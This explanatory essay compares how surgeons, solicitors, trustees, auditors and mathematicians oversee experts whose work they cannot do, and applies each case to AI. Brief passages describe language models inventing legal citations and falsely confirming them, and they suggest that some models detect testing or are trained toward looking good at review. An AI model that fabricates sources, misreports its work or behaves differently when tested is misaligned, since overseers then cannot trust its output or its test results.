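Comparing outcomes is difficult partly because the patients and hospitals differ. Anaesthesiologists tend to get the sickest patients and the most complex operations, which makes nurses look better than they are. Nurses who work without them are often in small rural hospitals with less intensive care, which worsens their results when patients need rescuing. Researchers can adjust for what is in the records, but a claim form doesn't show how frail a patient looked on the morning of the operation.

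Billing records also don't reliably show who was in the room. Medicare pays an anaesthesiologist for directing up to four anaesthetics at once, but only if she meets several conditions, such as taking part in the most demanding stages. If she fails to meet one, the hospital may bill the case under code QZ, which means that a nurse worked without medical direction, even if the anaesthesiologist helped with most of the case. In 2013, nearly half of the hospitals that billed Medicare only under this code had anaesthesiologists affiliated with them, according to Miller, Abouleish and Halzack (2016). Silber's undirected group also included patients for whom he found no anaesthesia bill. Errors like these mix directed and undirected cases and can hide a real difference between them.

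Anaesthesia is also so safe that harm is hard to detect. If it kills one patient in 100,000, Dulisse and Cromwell's sample would contain about five such deaths, and doubling the rate would add five more to the thousands of deaths from illness or surgery. A study of this size can rule out a very large increase in deaths from anaesthesia, but not a doubling.

AANA funded Dulisse and Cromwell's study and Negrusa's, while the American Board of Anesthesiology helped fund Silber's. The professions compete for the same work, and the billing codes affect their incomes. For example, one insurer cut payments for QZ cases by 15%, after which AANA (2025) collected members' stories. Each side has had good reason to fund the comparison most likely to help it, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

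Most states that opted out wanted to improve access to anaesthesia (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the impact of state "opt-out" policy*). Part of the doctors' case against opting out is that it hasn't done so. The letter to Washington's mayor cites seven studies since 2016 that found no meaningful improvement, and another from 2023 that found little change in how hospitals provided anaesthesia. (Thomas Miller, who worked for ASA, co-wrote four of the studies it lists.) But if opting out changes so little about who gives anaesthetics, it can't do much harm either, and comparing states is a poor way to find out whether supervision works.

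A competent overseer who is free to help probably saves some patients, though the evidence is weak. There is no good evidence that supervision by a surgeon saves any.

### When the surgeon pays for the anaesthetist's mistake

Some American courts used to treat the surgeon as the "captain of the ship", liable for the negligence of everyone in the operating room. Most courts now ask whether the surgeon controlled, or had the right to control, how the anaesthetist did the work. The surgeon's ability to give an anaesthetic doesn't determine liability.

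In *Harris v. Miller* (1994), a patient was severely injured during back surgery, and the family blamed a nurse anaesthetist employed by the hospital and also sued the surgeon. The Supreme Court of North Carolina abandoned its old presumption that surgeons control the people assisting them, partly because those people now have their own expertise. It still held that a jury could find this surgeon liable for the nurse's negligence. The hospital's manual placed nurse anaesthetists under the surgeon's supervision, which was evidence that he had the right to control what the nurse did.

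This test gives surgeons a bad incentive to keep quiet, because questioning a dose or giving orders about the anaesthetic creates evidence of control and leaves them more exposed to a lawsuit. They still can't ignore the anaesthetic completely, because they remain liable for their own negligence, such as carrying on with an operation after the nurse has told them to stop.

### What replaces the surgeon's competence

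When a surgeon who can't give anaesthetics supervises a nurse anaesthetist, patients are safe mainly because the nurse is competent to give them. *Integration of advanced practice providers into the Israeli healthcare system* reports that a nurse anaesthetist has qualified as a registered nurse, worked in acute care and earned at least a master's degree, and that she must keep renewing her certification. A state board can take away her licence. The hospital checks her credentials before she starts and tracks what goes wrong afterwards. An injured patient can sue her, and usually the hospital that employs her.

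She also works with monitors that let other people notice trouble. Professional standards require continuous checks on oxygen and breathing, and a blood pressure reading at least every five minutes. The machine that measures oxygen beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch drops as the oxygen level falls, so a surgeon who couldn't place a breathing tube can still hear that something is wrong while operating.

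AI systems have only some of these safeguards today. None has a professional licence like a nurse anaesthetist's. The nearest equivalent for medical software is FDA clearance, which covers a product for a stated use. AI systems have test results in place of the nurse's training and examinations, but their abilities are uneven, which makes the results a weaker guarantee. Monitoring depends on the job. Software that gave an anaesthetic could use the same monitors as the nurse, but no alarm sounds when software misses a lesion in a retinal photograph. A patient can't sue the software, and liability for its errors is unsettled. Payment may arrive before most of the other safeguards. Medicare proposed a framework in July 2026 for paying for "Software as a Medical Service", according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026).

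In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a computer-controlled system from Johnson & Johnson designed to take over part of the nurse anaesthetist's job by sedating healthy adults with propofol during colonoscopies. Too much propofol stops a patient's breathing, and no drug reverses its effects. Sedasys monitored oxygen and breathing, regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handpiece, and cut the dose if the patient stopped responding. A doctor who was not an anaesthesiologist could use it, but the FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Clinics therefore still needed the kind of professional the machine was supposed to make unnecessary. Sales were poor, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016.

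## Lawyers who answer for work done by others

The nurse anaesthetist's own licence makes up for much of what the surgeon doesn't know about anaesthetics, but English law firms give a lot of work to people who have no licence for it. Paralegals and clerks draft claims, file them at court and serve them on the other side, and a solicitor answers for the result. For about six months from September 2025, many of these people appeared to be committing a crime.

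### The Mazur case

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys hired a debt recovery firm to sue Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid fees. The debt recovery firm's Head of Commercial Litigation, a Mr Middleton, handled the claim. He wasn't a practising solicitor, having lost the right to practise in 2008. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), the regulator for England and Wales, let the debt recovery firm employ him on condition that a solicitor supervised his work. That solicitor, Robert Ashall, spoke to him regularly about individual cases and met him every month. Middleton gave the advice, drafted the claim and submitted it through the firm's online account.

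Under the Legal Services Act 2007, it is an offence to "carry on" the "conduct of litigation" without authorisation, and starting a claim is part of the conduct of litigation. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, argued that Middleton had broken this law. In September 2025 the High Court accepted their reading. The judge held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. He didn't decide which of these Middleton had done.

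Many firms and charities had worked the other way for decades. Law centres, which give free advice to people who can't afford a lawyer, may have five caseworkers for each solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not authorised to conduct litigation, got permission to join the case and appeal.

The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives won in the Court of Appeal on 31 March 2026. In *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), Sir Colin Birss distinguished the "conduct of litigation" from what it means to "carry on" that conduct. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation means to direct, control and be responsible for those tasks. A clerk who issues a claim for a solicitor is therefore doing a task, while the solicitor carries on the litigation.

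Under paragraph 187, an unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation on a solicitor's behalf, provided the solicitor keeps responsibility for it. That includes formal responsibility for the task and the solicitor's wider professional duties, such as maintaining proper standards of work and acting in the client's best interests. Delegation also requires "proper direction, management supervision and control", and how much is needed depends on the circumstances. Sometimes the solicitor must approve a document before it goes out. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample may be enough.

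Lady Justice Andrews agreed, but warned that the unauthorised person must really be acting for the solicitor. Otherwise that person commits an offence, even if the solicitor has lent her name to the litigation. CILEX accepted that a solicitor on holiday for a week could still be responsible for her staff's cases, but that one on a year's sabbatical could not.

This left some doubt about solicitors who supervise badly. The Court of Appeal had said in its summary for the press and public, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), that delegation was lawful "provided" the solicitor put appropriate arrangements in place. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, then published guidance suggesting that inadequate supervision could lead to a criminal conviction. In April the court amended its judgment to separate inadequate supervision from the criminal offence. Iain Miller, in *After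 Mazur, is bad supervision really a criminal offence?*, takes the offence to be limited to rare cases where the authorised lawyer's involvement is a sham, with poor supervision left to the regulators. Miller acted for CILEX, but the amended text supports him. CILEX's chief executive, Jennifer Coupland, confirmed in *Mazur* (2026) that nobody appealed further.

The test does not depend on whether the solicitor could have done the task as well as the clerk. The same was true in older cases. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor who was sometimes away for weeks had left litigation to an experienced but unqualified clerk. The House of Lords made the solicitor pay costs for the clerk's misconduct, and Lord Atkin said it made no difference to the court which of them had done the work.

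In an 1883 case that the Court of Appeal discussed, Lord Blackburn thought a solicitor could not delegate work in which he was giving the client his own skill and judgment. That limit seems right where a client has paid for a particular lawyer's opinion, but not where the client has knowingly paid for the software's opinion.

### What the English regulator expects of supervisors

The court left the details of supervision to regulators. The SRA's guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In the new version, *Effective supervision*, the SRA tells solicitors to consider whether they have "sufficient expertise and skills to understand the work" they supervise. This is close to requiring the ability to check the work. A solicitor can understand a pleading that she could not have written well herself.

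One case study in the guidance concerns a solicitor three years into her career who has to supervise an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The SRA treats the colleague's greater experience as a factor in deciding whether the solicitor can take on the role, but thinks the arrangement can work if roles are clear and the firm has proper controls.

The SRA is stricter about how much of the work supervisors see. It would not accept a solicitor who looks at the work of ten paralegals only every few months, or a firm that checks only a small sample of high-risk cases because it has too many to read. A small sample may be reasonable where work is standardised and low-risk. The sample should include work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to check, because people tend to ask about problems they have already noticed.

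Two fictional disciplinary cases show different ways supervision can fail. In the first, six paralegals use a template to advise buyers on new leases. The developer changes its standard lease, nobody updates the template, and clients get wrong advice for more than five years. The supervising partner never samples the letters, so whatever skill she has does not help the clients. Comparing one recent letter with one recent lease would have exposed the problem. In the SRA's example, the firm is fined £15,000.

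In the other case, twelve paralegals handle consumer claims by following a process map, and some of them ignore information that defendants have already sent. Their supervisor, whose background is in criminal litigation, works three days a week and has other duties. This firm pays £30,000 and hires three more experienced lawyers. The supervisor may have lacked the knowledge as well as the time, though the SRA's account doesn't separate the two.

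In a more encouraging example, a solicitor runs a team that handles small injury claims. Her staff may write to medical experts and summarise their reports, but she decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps the claim. Firms could likewise delegate routine work to AI and keep the work that needs judgment. But this would limit AI to the least important work, even if it became better than the solicitor at judging medical reports.

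### Applying the guidance to AI

The guidance has only a short passage on AI. Firms must subject AI output to "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance leaves firms to decide what review is appropriate.

Much of the guidance on supervising people applies poorly to AI. For example, supervision should always include some direct discussion with the person doing the work. A paralegal asked about a draft can say that she wasn't sure about clause nine. A solicitor who asks a language model the same question can get a fluent answer that may be a poor guide to where the draft is wrong. Under the guidance, supervisors can also check less when someone has a long record of doing similar work well. But an update can change an AI model without changing the product's name, so the 'record' may no longer apply.

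The criminal law is less of an obstacle. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, points out that AI has no separate legal personality. Software can't commit the offence in *Mazur*, and a solicitor who uses it to prepare a claim is carrying on the litigation herself. As with Kate and the Botox robot, the legal questions all concern the human. But unlike Ontario's doctors, English solicitors face roughly the same test whether they use a person or a machine, because they must supervise the work and answer for it either way.

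### The American rules

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.1, the closest to a competence rule, requires lawyers to represent clients with the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs.

Under the official comments to the rule, a lawyer doesn't have to know how to do the work already. She may take on a matter in a wholly unfamiliar field if she can become competent through study, or if she associates with a lawyer who is already competent in it. Suppose a divorce lawyer finds that her client's husband owns valuable patents. She can spend a few weekends learning how patents work, or she can bring in a patent lawyer. If she brings one in, she only needs to know enough to explain the problem and use the answer.

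Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of people who aren't lawyers. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people under them act in line with the profession's rules. A supervisor is responsible for a breach if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. So American disciplinary rules don't punish a supervisor for every mistake her staff make, although the client may still be able to sue. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3, which made it easier to apply the rule to software.

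The ABA addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts in the technology. How much of the output they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large number of long contracts may not need to read them all if she first tests the tool on a smaller set, reads those contracts herself and finds the summaries accurate. But she may not rely on the tool alone for anything that calls for her professional judgment.

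The lawyer in this example checks a few summaries to choose a reliable tool, then relies on it for work she will never see. But if she checked only summaries of office leases, and the remaining documents include a shipping contract governed by Greek law, she knows less about the tool's reliability than she thinks.

Both countries expect lawyers to know enough to judge delegated work, either in each case or through a sample, without requiring them to be able to do each task themselves. The English criminal offence is the exception, because it depends only on whether the lawyer really has responsibility.

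AI makes it easier for lawyers to acquire that knowledge. The ABA's comments allow association with a competent *lawyer*, so a chatbot doesn't count, but the divorce lawyer can still use one to study patents. If she then has the same chatbot draft a memo on the husband's patents, she may miss its errors because she learned the same errors from it. She would do better to learn from a textbook or a colleague, at least for the points on which the case depends.

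### Invented cases

The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* (2026). The best-known problem is that language models sometimes invent court cases, with names and references, and lawyers then cite them.

The leading English example is *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025), which the SRA describes in its warning notice. A solicitor and a barrister put false citations before the court. They faced an application to make them pay the costs they had wasted, and the court referred them to their regulators. In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to nonexistent cases.

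Any lawyer, and most people who aren't lawyers, can catch this kind of error by looking up the case in a legal database, even if they couldn't have done the work themselves. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, but a lawyer can usually do it by reading the case.

The check has to be independent of the system that produced the work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to check whether a case it had given him was real, and received a false confirmation. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Large firms can make a similar mistake. Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms* reports that Pinsent Masons gave a court references that AI had invented, then used AI to write a letter of explanation that was also wrong. The firm reported itself to the SRA.

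The SRA makes lawyers responsible for checking AI's work. Under its warning notice, reliance on AI is no defence, and supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. In October it proposed changes to its statement of what solicitors must be able to do, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026). Solicitors would have to check AI's legal research against primary sources (statutes and judgments), and a new section on supervision would cover the oversight of technology. In a separate consultation, the SRA asked for power to make solicitors take specific training where it has a concern about competence, according to Legal Futures' *SRA unveils plan for beefed-up continuing competence regime*.

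### Mistakes that survive a check

Checking primary sources catches invented cases and false quotations. It is much less useful for catching misreadings of real statutes, such as the one in *Mazur*, which people made without AI.

In November 2024 Ashall reported himself to the SRA because he was worried about Middleton's position. The SRA wrote back that section 21(3) of the 2007 Act permitted Middleton to do the reserved work because he worked for an authorised firm. A county court judge relied on this letter and let the claim against Mazur and Stuart go ahead. But section 21(3) only helps to define who is a "regulated" person, which is different from an "authorised" one. The SRA later abandoned its reading, and the Court of Appeal called the letter wrong in law.

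Suppose an AI system had written that letter as a memo for a busy solicitor. She looks up section 21(3), finds that it exists and covers employees, and signs. She has done what the October proposals ask. To see the mistake, she would need to know how the Act uses two similar words in different places, or at least suspect that the difference mattered. The judge heard lawyers argue the point and still didn't catch it. He had some excuse, since the letter came from the body that regulates solicitors, but in effect he trusted the source instead of checking the answer.

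Mazur and Stuart did see the mistake. They had no lawyer but had a strong reason to look for flaws in the argument. Litigation provides a check that doesn't depend on the supervising lawyer's skill, because an opponent gains by finding errors. Someone who asks for advice on a lease has no such opponent, and in the SRA's fictional case the bad advice lasted five years.

An opponent's arguments don't settle every question either. The High Court heard from the SRA and the Law Society and, according to the Court of Appeal, still got the main question wrong. Sir Colin Birss found this unsurprising given the arguments the judge had heard. When competent lawyers disagree about what a statute means, a supervisor reviewing an AI's answer may have only her own first impression to compare it with.

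Reviewers can also make good work worse. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026), a guest post by Peter Fields and Michaela Hardwick, describes a study of 523 early-career staff at the accounting firm KPMG. Researchers had an AI agent complete realistic client tasks alone, then gave the staff the same agent to work with. Of the staff, 50.1% did better than the AI alone, 25.8% did about as well, and 24.1% did worse.

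The people who did worse than the AI scored higher on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy than those who matched it. They challenged its work, but often over irrelevant points or in ways that steered it wrong. Those who matched it had mostly accepted its output. The participants were junior accountants and consultants at a firm that helped run the study, so the percentages may not apply to solicitors. Still, the study is evidence that general knowledge of a field doesn't guarantee the ability to check work in it.

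Fields and Hardwick complain that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator gives lawyers a practical way to assess whether their oversight of AI works. The criticism seems fair. A firm could plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many its solicitors find, which would be better evidence than a record that someone had reviewed every page.

### An AI law firm

In 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. The software writes to debtors and prepares the documents for small claims. The SRA allowed this with several safeguards: the system can't propose case law, it takes each step only with the client's approval, and named solicitors answer for everything it produces.

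The ban on case law removes the risk of invented cases, but it also leaves out legal research. That loss is small in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, where the facts usually matter more. The client's approval helps verify those facts. A plumber knows whether he fixed the boiler and how much the customer still owes, but he may not know whether the claim form is legally sound, so he depends on the firm for that.

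At launch, founder Philip Young read everything the system produced. The Law Society Gazette observed that he couldn't keep doing this if the business grew quickly. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young said he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. He told Law360 that he expected to concentrate on higher-risk work. It isn't clear whether he has made the change.

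*Mazur* probably allows it. In court, the SRA gave the simple debt claim as its example of work that a solicitor need not approve in advance. But the SRA had in mind staff who follow detailed flow charts, so that the professional judgment stays with the solicitor who wrote the charts. A language model has more freedom than those staff, because it still determines the wording of each letter even if Young writes its instructions and restricts what it does.

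Sampling works better for Garfield than it would for the family doctor with her retinal photographs, because Young can tell whether a debt claim is in order. It would quickly reveal a fault that affects every letter, like the outdated lease template, but it can easily miss a rare one. If one letter in 200 has a serious error, a random sample of 50 has about a 78% chance of including none of the faulty letters. Choosing the riskier letters improves the odds only if Young can predict where the system goes wrong, and AI sometimes fails on work that looks easy.

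## Trustees who rely on investment managers more expert than they are

A solicitor who samples debt claims can tell good ones from bad, but many trustees, who hold property for the benefit of other people, can't do the same with investments. Suppose a retired bus driver who has never bought a share becomes trustee of $600,000 that his sister left for her two young children. He has to keep the money invested for perhaps fifteen years.

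For most of the twentieth century, American trust law by default required trustees to choose investments themselves. Today they can leave the choice to a professional, and they may breach their duties if they don't.

### The duty to act personally

The old rule appears in section 171 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of American trust law. Trustees could not delegate acts that they could "reasonably be required personally to perform". They could hire plumbers and lawyers, but a comment on the section ruled out delegating the power to select investments. A Washington court had gone further in 1927 and treated a trustee who delegated as a guarantor, liable for any loss whether or not the delegation caused it.

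The old trust rule was not quite a competence rule, because it required trustees to do the investing themselves whether or not they were good at it. Ontario's rule for doctors would bar the bus driver from delegating the investing because he can't do it himself. The old trust rule also barred him from delegating it, but required him to invest even though he would do it badly.

Langbein (1994) explains in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law* that the nondelegation rule made more sense when trusts mostly held family land. The family lived on the estate and ran it, so the trustee had little to do. Shares and bonds need active management, which Langbein considers as demanding a specialty as stomach surgery. The rule also stopped trustees from resigning without a court's permission, and from charging for investment work that they then paid someone else to do. But the law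 could prevent both without requiring trustees to choose investments they lack the expertise to judge.

In practice, trustees took professional advice, which the rule permitted as long as they formed their own judgment about it. The bus driver would read a list of recommended bonds and agree to it. If the bonds did badly, the legal dispute would be about whether he had judged independently of his adviser, though it would have been more useful to ask whether he had picked a decent one. A trustee who took the duty seriously might overrule good advice. According to the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* (2000), the Law Commission, which reviews English law, thought the English ban could "force trustees to commit breaches of trust" in order to run a trust well.

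People with good lawyers avoided the American rule against delegation by writing a power to delegate into the trust, and Congress dropped the rule for pension funds in 1974. After that, it mostly restricted trusts set up by people with bad lawyers or none. Some states kept it for a long time. Montana Code Annotated's *Duty not to delegate* (1995) still had no exception for investments. The 2009 version, *Duty not to delegate entire administration of trust*, keeps the old wording but exempts investment and management functions.

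### Choosing, instructing and reviewing

The Restatement (Third) reversed the rule against delegation in 1992 and let trustees delegate as a prudent person would. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 turned this into a model statute. By 2008, 44 states and the District of Columbia had adopted versions of it, according to a Supreme Court count cited in Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*.

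Section 9 of the Act, which Colorado enacted in its Revised Statutes as *Delegation of investment and management functions*, lets trustees delegate whatever "a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate". Trustees must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's performance. A trustee who does this isn't liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care.

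The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) requires trustees choosing an agent to look into the agent's experience, past performance, professional licensing, and errors and omissions cover (insurance against professional mistakes). A trustee can find out all of this without knowing how to value a bond.

The trustee has to know what the money is for in order to set the manager's terms. Part IV of England's Trustee Act 2000, *Agents, nominees and custodians*, requires a written policy statement before an agent takes over a trust's investments. The statement might cover how much cash the trust needs to hand, the balance between income and growth, and any ethical limits. The trustee usually knows more about these points than the manager does. He knows, for example, that the older child starts college in six years.

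The trustee should also keep the right to sue the manager. The official comment on section 9 says a trustee could not prudently accept a contract that leaves the trust with no recourse against reckless mismanagement. The English Act bars terms that limit the agent's liability or permit conflicts of interest, unless they are "reasonably necessary". This exception is large, because fund managers' standard terms generally include both kinds of term, and the *Trustee Act 2000 Explanatory Notes* give that as the reason for allowing them.

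English trustees have no fixed timetable for reviews, but they must intervene when they see a need, by giving the manager directions or ending the appointment. The bus driver can check that the manager has followed the policy statement and compare the returns with those of an index fund, a low-cost fund that tracks a whole market. He will find it harder to see a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. A manager can make steady profits for years by selling what is in effect insurance against a market crash, and the record looks excellent until the crash comes. Bernard Madoff also reported steady returns to his clients, but he had invented them. Asking who held the assets would have helped the clients more than studying the returns, since Madoff held the assets himself.

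Some decisions stay with the trustee however good the manager is. Trustees of an English private trust can't use the Trustee Act 2000 to delegate decisions about how to distribute its assets. A bus driver serving as trustee, for example, would still have to decide whether a child should get money from the trust for a motorbike. American trustees can't delegate the running of the whole trust.

### When a trustee has to delegate

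Under the Restatement (Third), a trustee "may sometimes have a duty" to delegate investment functions, and can abuse his discretion by imprudently failing to do so. The bus driver is clearly the kind of trustee who might have this duty, especially if he plans to pick shares himself. He may not need to hire a manager just for his trust, since Langbein expected most small trusts to use pooled investments such as mutual funds, where a professional picks the investments for all the investors.

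Unlike trustees who rely on more expert managers, banks cite their own superior investment skill as the main reason people choose them as trustees, a New York court observed in a decision on FindLaw. The court thought a bank would generally not delegate investment work, because the cost of delegating would affect its own pay.

This is almost the reverse of a competence rule, since a trustee may have to delegate if they can't invest and has less reason to if they invest well. One explanation is that a doctor can refer the patient to someone else, but a trustee can't avoid investing, because leaving $600,000 in a current account is an investment decision too. Delegation by trustees also resembles referral, because the manager answers for their own work.

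### Directors and auditors

Company directors rely on experts in much the same way. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors are "fully protected" under section 141(e) of the state's *General Corporation Law* when they rely in good faith on an expert's advice. They must reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care.

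Delaware directors, unlike Australian ones, don't have to investigate an expert's report for themselves, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). The limit on their reliance comes from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which directors had approved the sale of their company after considering it for two hours. The court distinguished good faith reliance from "blind reliance". A director doesn't have to know how to value a company, but must be able to tell whether anyone has valued it. She should also notice if the banker recommending a sale gets paid only if the sale goes through.

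Auditors who rely on experts have more to do than trustees. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of American public companies. Its standard *AS 1210* covers outside specialists whom auditors hire, such as a petroleum engineer who estimates how much oil a company has. The auditor must assess the engineer's licence, experience, reputation and ties to the company, agree with the engineer on the work to be done, and judge whether the findings fit the other evidence. If the engineer's ties affect objectivity, the auditor must check more of the work or hire someone else.

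When a company's own specialist has made an estimate, the auditor doesn't have to redo the work but must test the company data behind it, according to PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025). An auditor may be unable to calculate what a pension plan will owe in 2060, but she can check that the actuary had the right ages for the employees. PCAOB inspectors have found some auditors who didn't test this kind of data and others who only put a specialist's report in the file.

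This is a useful model for overseeing AI. The family doctor could likewise check that a retinal photograph belongs to the right patient, and ask why the software cleared a patient whose sight is getting worse.

### Can an AI be the agent?

Palkowski argues that a trustee could delegate investment to an AI under section 9, because the Act doesn't define "agent" and courts look at how carefully the trustee delegated. But an agent owes the trust a duty of care and, by accepting the job, submits to the state's courts, and software can't do either. If the bus driver chose an AI carefully and it lost the money, he wouldn't be liable and the children would have nobody to sue. The argument works better if the agent is the company that provides the AI.

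Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, takes the opposite view of English law. He argues that delegates must be legal persons who can bear responsibility, so AI may handle operational tasks but can't exercise a trustee's discretion. This argument holds however capable AI becomes. He also argues that trustees' decisions need human judgment that AI lacks, which is less convincing. One of his examples is a 1987 case in which a man asked for the 46 eightieths he was entitled to of the shares in a company that owned a hotel. The court refused because a controlling stake would be worth more than 46 eightieths of the shares' total value, a point current language models can easily explain.

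Many trustees will face the more ordinary question of what to do about a human manager who uses AI. Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, argues that the trustee needs to know about this use and should consider it when setting the terms of the delegation and reviewing the manager's performance.

### Reasons to trust an expert

You can reasonably rely on a human expert whose work you can't judge if independent bodies have vouched for her, she has a record of results, you can compare her with competitors, she faces consequences for her mistakes, and you know roughly what might tempt her to cheat you.

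Comparing managers with each other and with an index fund is a method that carries over to AI fairly well. Several companies sell capable models that can be compared, and an index fund is a good benchmark whether a person or an AI picks the investments. But two managers may use the same model without the trustee knowing, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Most work other than investing also has no benchmark like an index fund.

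An investment manager's past results are weak evidence of skill, even when the manager is a person. Suppose a manager's skill beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, but luck typically moves each year's result by 6 points either way. Over n years, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to about 6/√n points. It takes 36 years to fall to 1 point, half the manager's real advantage, which is roughly where statisticians start to rule out luck. By then an AI developer will have replaced the model many times. Testing a model on old market data doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have learned from its training data what happened next. Tracz adds, in an introduction reprinted by LexBlog, that markets change over time and provide limited data.

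In some other fields, an AI could have a better track record than any person. In an afternoon, an insurer could test a model on 10,000 old claims with known outcomes, and the record would apply to every copy of that model. The result would still be weak evidence of how the next version would perform. Some models also pick up on signs that they are being tested, which could make the result less reliable.

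Credentials mostly fail to show whether an AI adviser is competent. A company that sells AI investment advice may have a licence, but the licence is better evidence about the company than about the model. Brown adds that AI advice wouldn't count as the "proper advice" English trustees must obtain, because the adviser needs to be licensed.

Liability depends on the contract and on whether the company can pay. It was already imperfect with human managers because of their standard terms. Erskine (2026) warns in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* that some US states are weakening trust law's protection of beneficiaries as AI turns from a tool into an agent.

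The biggest difference is in motives. Fund managers may want higher fees, commissions or a good year before bonuses, and trustees and auditors know to ask about these motives. They can ask the same questions of the company selling the AI, which might steer clients towards its own products. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules against this in 2023 but later withdrew them.

Questions about conflicts of interest don't work for the model itself. It has no salary or shares to declare, and its training may have rewarded something slightly different from investing well, such as results that look good at the next review. A model could fill in the kind of questionnaire that auditors sometimes send specialists, but its answers would be poor evidence of what it will do.

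### Could institutions supply what is missing?

These safeguards didn't always exist for investment managers either. In 1940, federal law began requiring American investment advisers to register, half a century before the Restatement let trustees delegate to them. Regulators could similarly license AI systems, as some people propose for medicine, and require developers to carry insurance. Courts might impose some of the liability themselves. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that duties of loyalty and care can arise from how a company designs and markets an AI system and how people rely on it.

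Overseers could also learn to notice when a system is failing without understanding how it works. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera applies this to directors whose companies use AI to detect misconduct. They don't need to master the models, but they should know where the company relies on them and regularly reconsider whether it should. Warning signs that a director with no technical training can understand include an alert rate that stays oddly constant and whistleblower complaints that don't match the system's reports.

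Institutions could probably supply credentials and liability within a few years if governments wanted them to, but motives are harder to deal with. Lawmakers who regulated fund managers already knew a lot about greed, whereas AI developers still have to find out what their models are aiming at. Making developers pay for losses gives them a reason to find out, but it doesn't give them a way to do so.

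Liability also works unusually well for trusts because lost money, unlike a patient's lost eyesight, can be replaced. If a manager carelessly loses $100,000 of the children's inheritance, a court can order the manager to pay it back.

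## Mathematicians accepting proofs they could not have found

Mathematics is the clearest case of people checking work they couldn't have done. A mathematician who gets a proof from an AI system can ignore the system's record and check the proof. A bus driver, by contrast, has to judge an investment manager by credentials and past results, because he can't check the manager's decisions.

### Finding an answer and checking it

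To find two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, you could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers, and on the 23rd try you would find that 83 goes in exactly 97 times. But if someone gives you 83 and 97, you can confirm them with one multiplication, no matter who found them or how. Adding two digits to the number means nearly ten times as many primes to try, but only a little more multiplication.

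Computer scientists put questions like this in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The certificate for "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is 83, and the certificate for "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is the completed grid. A "no" may not have a certificate. For example, there may be no short proof that an enormous sudoku has no solution.

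Another class, P, contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that NP is larger at 96%, down from 97% before AI systems refuted a related assumption about how slow the search for some certificates must be. If P and NP are the same, finding an answer is never much harder than checking it, at least in this technical sense, and a competence rule would exclude much less.

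### Questioning a prover you don't trust

A verifier can check more if she can ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and his daughter says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the socks, puts them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the socks are the same colour, she can only guess, so her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she is right all ten times, he can be almost certain that she is telling the truth, even though he can't see the difference himself.

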